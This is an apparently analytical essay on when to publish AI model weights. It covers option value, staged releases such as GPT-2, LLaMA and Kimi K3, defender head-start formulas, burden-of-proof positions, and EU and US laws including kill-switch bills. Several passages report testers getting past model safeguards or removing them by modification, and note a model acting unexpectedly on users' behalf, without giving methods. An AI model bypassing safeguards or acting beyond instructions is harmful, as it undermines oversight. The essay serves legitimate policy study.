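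A company that hosts a model can follow this advice by opening it to low-risk customers first and blocking requests about dangerous biology until the company knows more. If it can withdraw the model completely, the chance of being stuck is zero, and so is the right-hand side of the rule. Publishing the model makes it available to every sector on the same day. Use may still spread slowly, for example because of hardware costs, but nobody can stop it from spreading further if evidence of harm emerges.

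### Gradual release when only use teaches

Acemoglu and Lensman's case for delay assumes that people learn about a technology's harms whether or not it is adopted. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that learning requires adoption. In Gans's two-period model, the chance of discovering that a technology is harmful equals the share of the economy that adopts it, so there is no chance of discovering harm while the technology stays in the laboratory.

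If adoption is reversible, this favours moving faster. In the numbers of the release example, a developer that hosts its model fully for one period gets that period's expected payoff, learns the truth and continues only if the model is benign. It should launch if

(1 − p)B − pH + δ(1 − p)B > 0

which gives a threshold of

p* = (1 + δ)B/((1 + δ)B + H) = 1.9/10.9 = 17.4%

The threshold for hosting was 10% when the developer would learn the truth by waiting. Here it is higher because the developer has no other way to learn, so it is worth accepting an expected loss in the first period to find out whether there is a gain in the second. (Gans's manuscript prints a minus sign where its own payoffs give a plus, which would put the threshold at 20.9%.)

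Suppose instead that adoption is irreversible but the developer can choose its scale, x, between 0 and 1. At an 8% probability of harm, the plan is worth

0.20x + 0.648x(1 − x) + 0.18

The first term is the payoff from what the developer releases now. The middle term is the value of learning. If the model is harmful, use reveals this with probability x, and the developer then avoids the harm from the share it hasn't yet released, 1 − x. The last term is what the developer would get in the second period if it learned nothing. The best scale of release is about 0.65.

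| Plan, if only use reveals the truth | Value |
|---|---|
| Release nothing now, publish next period | 0.18 |
| Publish everything now | 0.38 |
| Release 65% irreversibly, then decide on the rest | 0.46 |
| Host at full scale, then decide | 1.03 |

Published weights don't fit the third row, because a publisher can choose only 0 or 1, and the middle term is zero at both. A developer that publishes nothing learns nothing, and one that has published everything has no release left to hold back, whatever it discovers. So an advocate of open weights can't use Gans's argument to justify publishing now as a way to inform the developer's own later decision, though the argument does support hosting. Publication may have the separate benefit of teaching other people things that help them defend themselves.

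Gans compares how learning affects first-period adoption in each case. An optimist here is someone who would adopt the technology even with no prospect of learning. In the example, this means they put the probability of harm below 10%.

| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If it is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down, pessimists may speed up |
| By waiting | No change | Optimists slow down, pessimists don't change |

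Gans doesn't try to settle which kind of learning is better for AI. Laboratory tests work well when the real world behaves like the laboratory, as it roughly does for drugs and building materials, but less well when the harm depends on how millions of people change their behaviour. Without releasing a model, a developer can probably learn whether it can design an attack, but not how many people would try to use it for one.

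### The value of a test

Most developers can learn both by waiting and by releasing a model in stages. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, study the same situation in land use. A country that wants to know whether there is oil under a forest can wait for new geological evidence or drill part of the site. Waiting gives it a fixed chance of finding out, and drilling adds to that chance, by more the larger the area drilled. "Testing value" is their term for the extra value of being able to learn by drilling.

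Earlier economists had assumed that any development, however small, would reveal everything, so the best plan was often to clear a tiny plot and wait. Attanasi and Montesano's assumption is more realistic for AI, because a trial with 50 friendly customers reveals common faults but probably not rare or malicious uses.

One of their results is that the chance to learn by developing can make a decision-maker develop less. Take the two-period release example again at an 8% probability of harm, and suppose that waiting has a 20% chance of revealing the truth. That is below the 31% needed to justify waiting, so the developer should publish everything. Now suppose that use can also reveal the truth, with an additional chance that rises in proportion to the scale of release, up to 60%. If a partial release were possible, the developer should release only 59%. This plan is worth 0.445, compared with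 0.38 for publishing everything, so the testing value is 0.065.

Staging gives a developer that would otherwise have held everything back a reason to release something. It is therefore a compromise that can be better than releasing everything or nothing, but only when there is an intermediate option. For AI models that option is hosted access, which is a better test than drilling because the developer can withdraw it.

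### Speed limits and the last step

The models so far assume that the decision-maker wants what is best for society. Koh and Sanguanmoo drop that assumption. In their model, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale it back. The firm learns both by waiting and by use, and knows at least as much as the regulator. It also wants to move faster than is best for society, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

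The proposed solution is a cap on how far the firm may scale the technology, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose itself, given what it knows. Below the cap, the firm pays no tax and can do as it likes.

A speed limit is enough because the firm errs only by moving too fast. If even a firm that cares too little about harm stays below the limit, it has probably learned something worrying, and society would want it to hold back too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no combination of taxes and limits guarantees society a better worst-case result than this speed limit, whatever the firm knows and however strongly it favours speed. If the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is also the only rule that both provides this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it later.

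Their proof allows for levels that are far apart, so the large jump to publication doesn't contradict it. A regulator could define the levels as internal testing, selected customers, all customers and published weights. It could raise the cap gradually up to the third level, but publishing the weights is all-or-nothing, so anything the regulator wants to learn first has to come from the earlier levels. Once the weights are published, the firm no longer controls how far the technology spreads, and the regulator has no one it can require to slow the spread. The model also treats every level as irreversible, which makes it too cautious about the levels at which the firm still hosts the model.

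### GPT-2, LLaMA and Kimi K3

Developers have tried several ways of staging the release of weights. A stage can preserve option value only if what developers learn during it could lead them to stop before the next one.

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. Fearing misuse, it first published only a version less than a tenth of that size, then two larger ones in May and August. It released the full weights 264 days after the announcement, according to Commey. Each step was irreversible, so this is the closest real case to releasing a fraction of a technology. People's use of a small model doesn't show what they would do with a more capable one, so the test was imperfect.

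OpenAI learned from the staged release of GPT-2. When it published the largest version, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, that readers found the text convincing, and that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI could have stopped at any point, since it alone held the remaining weights, but it seems to have set no public threshold for doing so. By August, two graduate students at Brown University had published their own model of the same size as the largest version, so stopping would have achieved much less in November than in May.

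Meta staged the release of LLaMA by limiting who could get the weights. In February 2023 it offered them to researchers who applied, and about a week later someone posted a download link on the public forum 4chan. Nothing Meta learned from the first stage could have prevented this wider release, because any recipient could make the weights public without Meta's approval. If each of 100 recipients independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, there is a 63% chance that at least one will.

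Outsiders learned a good deal about Kimi K3 during the eleven days when it was available only as a hosted service. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that K3 scored 32.2% overall in the assessment by UK AISI and CAISI, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The low score was a reason to go ahead with the release, but the testers also found weak safeguards, which were a reason to pause.

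No decision depended on either finding. Moonshot AI had promised on the first day to release the weights by July 27. In its announcement, the company said it would use the time until then to work with hosting companies and software maintainers on a reliable rollout, and it named no safety result that would change the date. Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026) page showed a countdown clock and the number of people waiting. Moonshot could have broken its promise, but by then a delay would have been public and embarrassing.

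This was close to the plan "commit now to publishing next period" from the release example. That plan has simple option value but no quasi-option value, however much anyone learns in between. Moonshot still did more than many other developers. Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss all came out with their weights on the day their developers announced them, although OpenAI had delayed gpt-oss for private tests.

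### Giving defenders a head start

A stage can also be useful without changing the final decision. In a defender-first window, selected defenders get the model before the public and use it to find and fix weaknesses. The window's value depends on whether they finish before the public release.

Commey gives a formula for this. Suppose defenders deploy their protection at a rate of μ per year, adversaries find a substitute at a rate of λ per year, and the developer publishes after τ years. The head start succeeds if the defenders deploy before both of the other events. The probability density of deployment at time t is μe^(−μt), and the chance that adversaries still have no substitute by then is e^(−λt). Multiplying these and adding up over the window gives

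P(success) = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first factor is the chance that defenders win a race with no time limit. The second is the chance that the race ends before the window closes.

Take slow defenders, with μ = 0.5, and fast adversaries, with λ = 4. Defenders then need two years on average and adversaries three months. With a one-year window,

P(success) = 0.5/4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)) = 0.111 × 0.989 = 11%

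A longer window hardly helps, because the adversaries have almost always won by the end of the year. The table also shows Commey's illustrative starting values, where defenders need about five months on average and adversaries just over a year.

| Deployment rate (μ) | Substitution rate (λ) | Window (τ) | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 year | 11.0% |
| 0.5 | 4 | No end | 11.1% |
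| 1 | 4 | 1 year | 19.9% |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 11 days | 7.2% |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 3 months | 41.9% |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | 1 year | 70.2% |
| 2.5 | 0.95 | No end | 72.5% |

For the slow defenders, doubling the speed of deployment nearly doubles the chance of success, while extending the window forever adds a tenth of a percentage point. Funding engineers to install patches may therefore help more than extra months of secrecy. For the faster defenders, lengthening the window helps a lot at first. A gap like Kimi K3's would be too short for most of them, even if Moonshot had used it for this purpose.

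The formula describes one typical deployment and leaves out several problems. Some patches don't work. Selected defenders protect only the systems they look after, which may not include a small software project. Defenders who receive the weights can also leak them, and their leak rate adds to λ. If 50 recipients each leak at a rate of 0.02 a year, λ rises by 1, and the chance of success in a one-year window falls from 70% to 56%. The developer can avoid most of that loss by giving defenders hosted access instead of the weights, provided its safeguards don't refuse their work. Hugging Face's investigators ran into such refusals.

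Nobody has measured μ. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks AI-assisted reports of software flaws and passes them on to defenders. Commey points out that the announcement gives no figures for how fast anyone fixes the flaws. Until such figures exist, a developer can't show that its window is long enough.

### What a stage needs

Each stage of a release needs a question that evidence from that stage can answer. For example, Moonshot warned in its announcement that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are unclear. Hosted use could show how often this happens and how serious it is. It can't settle whether the model is safe to publish, because that depends partly on how the model behaves after people modify its weights.

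The developer also has to be willing to act on what it learns. Suppose hosting provides 80% of the benefit of publication, the model's effects last indefinitely and the probability of harm is 8%. Hosting for one period before publishing then gives up 0.184 in expected benefit. The stage is worth that loss if it has at least about a 3% chance of exposing a harmful model and stopping its publication, which almost any serious stage would have. But if the developer will publish whatever it finds, that chance is zero and the stage only delays the benefits.

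The developer should set the stopping rule before the results come in, because a rule written afterwards is too easy to fit to them. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) shows how a firm can go wrong without one. In the worst case for the regulator, nothing bad happens for a while, and each quiet month makes the firm just optimistic enough to continue, though society would prefer it to stop. This is most likely when harm comes in rare, extreme events, because people would then see no disasters for a while whether or not the technology was safe. A hard limit prevents this, and the regulator should raise it only when its own evidence improves. For a model release, the rule could be that the weights stay private if outside testers get past the safeguards on a modified version and the model then completes a simulated attack.

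The weights have to stay secure throughout a staged release. A theft or leak during a hosted stage has the same effect as publishing them, regardless of the release rule. If a stage involves sharing copies, security depends on the least careful recipient. Hosting also lets rivals train on the model's answers, which may bring substitutes sooner. A long stage therefore needs to keep producing evidence to justify these risks.

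Finally, moving to the next stage should depend on milestones instead of dates. Commey suggests using tested patches, protected systems and coverage of widely used open-source software as milestones. With Commey's starting values, defenders given three months would still be unprepared on publication day 54% of the time. If the developer waited until defenders had finished preparing, the chance of a successful head start would rise from 42% to 72%.

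Making release depend on a milestone can also turn a temporary stage into a permanent one, especially if the developer earns more from hosting and decides for itself when the defenders are ready. The rule should therefore list the events that reopen the decision. Commey's examples include new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models and defenders' failure to deliver the patches they promised. If a comparable open model appears, defenders lose their head start over sophisticated attackers, and the developer should keep withholding its own weights only if releasing them would still add enough harm of some other kind.

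## Who must prove what under current policies and laws?

A developer that releases a model in stages usually writes its own rule for moving to the next stage. The laws now in force mostly require large developers to explain how they make such decisions, and don't require proof that a model is safe to publish. Supporters and opponents of changing this disagree about who should supply the evidence and who should lose if it is inconclusive.

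### Four positions on the burden of proof

| Position | Who must supply evidence | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Permit by default | Whoever wants a restriction | The developer may publish |
| Test every sufficiently capable model | The developer | Unsettled |
| Apply stricter triggers to open weights | The developer | The developer limits or stages the release |
| Require a demonstration of safety for each tier | The developer | The model stays in a more restricted tier |

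AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues for permitting release by default. It accepts that a developer may be unable to withdraw a model that proves dangerous, but argues that governments should restrict open models only if the evidence of unacceptable risk meets a minimum level of confidence and less burdensome measures won't work. Its best argument is that vague safety duties are harder for publishers of open models to meet, because they can't monitor their users as a company with a hosted model can. Publishers will therefore release only models well behind the best, and everyone else will have to rent the best AI from a few firms.

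The article's weak point is that it counts low confidence in a risk estimate as a reason not to act. In Bernanke's marbles example, thin evidence is a reason to wait, because the next observation could change the estimate a great deal. That supports only a temporary hold while evidence is arriving, so the article's case against permanent bans is stronger. Its factual premise is also out of date. In August 2025 it could say that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but a year later Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 significantly increased attackers' abilities.

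AI Frontiers would accept a duty to obtain outside evaluations before release and to document the decision. That is close to the second position, which is that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should face mandatory tests. Amodei took this position in his reply to the July 2026 industry letter. It doesn't require anyone to decide in advance whether open weights are more dangerous. Anthropic adds that the tests would have to be global and include China.

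A duty to test isn't a standard of proof, because it doesn't specify which results would block a release. Hosted and published models also need different test procedures, because a tester can fairly assess a hosted model with its safeguards on but has to assess a published one with them removed.

The fourth position puts the heaviest burden on developers. *Beyond the Binary*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes that developers open their models only as far as they can demonstrate safety:

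- Most models could still be fully open, and developers wouldn't have to withdraw existing ones.
- If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only credentialed researchers could download it, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank vet their users.
- Other researchers could work with a model in a "sandbox", a controlled environment that doesn't give them the raw weights.

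The think tank's best argument is that companies now apply very different standards to similar models. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its Opus 4 model might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The same year, DeepSeek published an updated R1 with few constraints, and it scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure dangerous abilities, so R1 may have been less risky, but no common standard required anyone to test it for those abilities.

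A developer can recall a model kept in a sandbox, but not one that vetted researchers have downloaded, as Meta discovered when LLaMA leaked. The download tier therefore needs a standard of proof close to the one for full publication. The proposal could also permanently block open release if, as Krueger argues, tests can't show that a system is safe. The think tank accepts that some models may never qualify for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

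### The Concordia AI and Z.ai framework

The most detailed version of the third position is the framework that Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety, published with Z.ai in 2026. It adapts a general framework for advanced AI that has "red lines", which are unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which are early warnings that call for more safeguards. Tse and colleagues keep the same lines for open weights but want developers to react earlier. They assess a release on four dimensions:

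- **Deployment environment:** where people will run the model, and under what oversight.
- **Threat source:** who or what could cause harm, including attackers, careless users and faults that appear after fine-tuning.
- **Enabling capability:** what the model can do without safeguards, especially any ability that an attack can't succeed without.
- **Societal resilience:** how well society can withstand the harm and recover from it.

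A release crosses the threshold when the first three dimensions together outpace the fourth. Developers are to judge the four together, without a separate pass mark for each.

The case for more conservative triggers follows from the first three dimensions. A hosted model's safeguards and access controls reduce the risk from a dangerous ability. Publishing the model removes them and exposes it to every kind of attacker at once, so the same ability is more likely to cause harm. Developers also have to measure the worst case, which is what the model can do after a well-resourced outsider has modified it.

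Together, the two changes make the standard stricter for published weights. Suppose a company may host a model that scores up to 60 on some hacking test with its safeguards on. To publish the weights, it might have to show that the model scores no more than 50 with the safeguards removed. These numbers are invented, because Tse and colleagues don't say how much lower the limit should be. They also don't give a required level of confidence.

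Most of this argument is about how likely misuse is, and would apply even if a developer could recall the weights after a year. In the release example, it raises the estimate of harm. The chance to learn more before taking an irreversible step is another reason for caution, which appears in the framework mainly as advice to release in stages.

The fourth dimension can make the framework more permissive. Tse and colleagues accept that publication may strengthen society's defences, and that community safety work might justify higher limits over time. They also say that whether a model is acceptable can depend on how resilient the society receiving it is. But a publisher can't choose which societies receive its weights. A test based on the least prepared country that could suffer serious harm may be very strict, while one based on the developer's own country ignores most of the people at risk.

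The assessment places a model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Condition | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is broadly acceptable, even from versions with the safeguards removed | Publishes the weights with documentation, and follows reports of their effects |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if developers and hosting platforms reduce it | Stages the release, limits access to vetted people or particular uses, or hosts the model while deciding about the weights |
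| Red | The model crosses a red line | Suspends or postpones the release and re-evaluates the model |

The rules for open and closed models differ most in the yellow zone. A company can host a yellow-zone model widely if it checks customers' identities and filters their requests. It can't enforce either control once the weights are published, so for open weights "yellow" means that the developer shouldn't yet publish without restrictions.

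A model can also turn out to be red after its release. Tse and colleagues say that mitigation must then shift to "ecosystem-level responses", because nobody can reverse the publication. The measures they describe for published models include identity checks and monitoring by hosting platforms, shared warnings about incidents, and techniques for tracing modified copies back to the original. They concede that monitoring doesn't restore the developer's view of how people use the model, and that the tracing can be defeated with some effort.

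These measures don't stop someone who runs a private copy. They matter only as far as they raise r, the share of later harm that a publisher can still prevent. In the release example, the required confidence was still 98% even when the publisher could prevent half of that harm. The limits of the measures prescribed for a red model that is already public are therefore a strong argument for a demanding test before release.

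Two parts of the framework could weaken that test. It calls for the most intensive evaluation only when an open model surpasses the best closed models, and for lighter checks when it is well behind them. But an open model that trails the best closed models can still add a lot to what attackers can do, because the closed models' safeguards stop attackers from using some of their abilities. Tse and colleagues also present GLM-5.3 as an example of good staging, because vetted security partners tested it before Z.ai offered it more widely and then published the weights. They don't say which zone it belonged to. Fasano and colleagues later got past its safeguards at least 64% of the time, so the example supports the staging more than the decision to publish the weights.

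### What the laws in force require

The European Union's AI Act applies to both open and closed models. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. According to Tse and colleagues, the Code expects developers of openly licensed models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, attack them in tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The Code also recognises that developers can't easily monitor published models. *Beyond the Binary* reports that the Code therefore encourages them to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to users.

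This gives the developer the burden of producing evidence, but it doesn't set a standard of proof. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the Code's rule on thresholds, which requires companies that sign to define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The companies choose where the tiers begin.

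The EU also treats anyone who significantly changes a model's abilities, generality or systemic risk as the "provider" of the modified model, with a provider's duties. When a modified copy causes problems, regulators can then pursue the person who modified it as well as the original provider, if they can identify that person.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*).

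Neither state sets a higher standard of proof for publishing weights than for hosting a model. A company can comply by writing a lenient framework and following it. A revenue threshold is also poorly suited to open weights, because a company that gives away its best model may earn too little to be covered, however dangerous the model is.

### American policy since 2024

In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, concluded that the evidence on the marginal risks and benefits of open weights didn't justify restrictions, but also didn't show that restrictions would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds of concern and act if necessary.

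The government delayed restrictions while developers went on publishing models, whereas the argument for waiting until more is known would delay publication. NTIA kept open the option of a later rule, but that rule could protect people only from models not yet released.

The monitoring system NTIA wanted would have depended on political support. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded his predecessor's order on AI safety standards and reporting, and by that summer the White House was leaning towards promoting American open-weight models. Roll Call reported that in June 2026 Trump signed an order establishing voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. In September The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) described legislation to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

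Other proposals would make some oversight compulsory. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes a Senate bill that would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to frontier models. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

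The FRONTIER Act lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", so a company releasing the weights of a model it had already hosted would have to assess the model again and publish a new report on its abilities and risks. But the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that the report is due "before or when" the company deploys the model, so the company could publish it at the same time as the weights, too late for anyone outside the company to object.

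The bill also defines an acceptable level of risk. A developer's precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. This is the ordinary net present value rule. It doesn't count what a developer could learn by waiting, so in the release example, a model with an 8% probability of harm would pass even though waiting was worth more than publishing it.

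Independent assessors would apply this test only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, estimates that roughly five companies meet these thresholds. Smaller publishers of capable models would be exempt from the assessment but would still have reporting duties.

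LegiScan's *US HB9925* page lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17. If the FRONTIER Act passed, it would also override the closely related parts of the California, New York and Illinois laws.

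### Can an order reach published copies?

*The EU can now inspect AI models*, published by The Next Web in August 2026, reports that the European Commission gained the power that month to restrict a general-purpose model's access to the EU market. Such an order could stop a company from offering downloads in Europe and put pressure on hosting sites, but it couldn't remove files from private machines. Recalls work for faulty cars because most owners want the fault fixed, but the people it is most important to take a dangerous model away from will want to keep it.

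The FRONTIER Act has the most carefully drafted power of this kind. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A first order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and could be renewed.

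An order would normally cover modified versions of the model, including those that had been fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone with no connection to the developer who had already downloaded the weights could go on using them.

The same power could work well before publication. If an American company followed Moonshot's approach with Kimi K3 and hosted a model before publishing it, the Secretary could stop the release on a preliminary finding, without notice if the danger were urgent enough. The hold could last up to 45 days, which would give time to gather evidence. At a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order, so the government would bear the burden of proof on a short deadline, when little was known.

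The Secretary would also need to hear about the danger in time. The largest developers' assessors would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours, but *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that nobody would have to escalate a warning about any other developer.

A second House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown after incidents such as a loss of control or unintended conduct that killed at least ten people. Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that companies could be fined up to $20 million a day for ignoring such an order.

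A developer that only publishes weights would be exempt. The bill covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or programming interface and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A large cloud company that hosts another developer's open model might be covered, but it could shut down only its own service. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observes that open-weight models can't have a kill switch. He expects supporters of open models to fear that officials will later widen the definition and impose a duty that publishers can't meet. The bill gives some basis for that fear, since it requires the department to update its definitions every year and to consider how companies make weights available.

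The exemption is realistic, but it creates an odd incentive, because a company must prove that it can switch off a model it hosts but is exempt if it has given up that ability. An equivalent protection for published weights would have to take effect before release, and the bill contains none.

### What companies promise

Companies' own policies could fill some of these gaps. In December 2025 METR compared the safety policies of twelve developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine gave conditions for halting a deployment. The twelve didn't include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai or Mistral, which have published many of the leading open-weight models.

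The threshold definitions that METR quotes don't include a confidence level. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, Anthropic aims for "acceptable levels" of risk, and Amazon promises "appropriate safeguards". Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible. xAI relies more on numerical test scores, but a limit on a score doesn't set a required probability that the model is safe. One board could demand 90% confidence and another 99%, and both could comply with these policies.

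The policies also differ in what they compare a model with, which matters a great deal for open weights.

| Company | Dangerous level of help with weapons | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | Help for attackers with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |
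| Meta | Help that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Whatever else can provide the same help |

Meta's test becomes easier to pass each time another company publishes a capable model. The other two tests have fixed baselines, so enough small increases would eventually cross their thresholds. Fixed baselines partly address the problem that each release can make the next one look harmless.

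Irreversibility isn't among the nine common elements that METR identifies. Most of the policies assume that the developer keeps control of its model. Eleven of the twelve commit the developer to protecting weights from theft, which does little once the developer releases them. The clearest exception is the Concordia AI and Z.ai framework, which treats the inability to recall a model as a reason for stricter limits. However, the framework is guidance for developers and doesn't commit Z.ai to following it. OpenAI also took irreversibility into account when it delayed gpt-oss and tested attacks on the model.

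METR's comparison is a year old, and companies can change their policies at any time. Two months after METR published the comparison, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Companies can also release a model without showing that they followed their policy. *Beyond the Binary* notes that Meta released the weights of Llama 4 without publishing an assessment of the model against Meta's own framework, which didn't require one.
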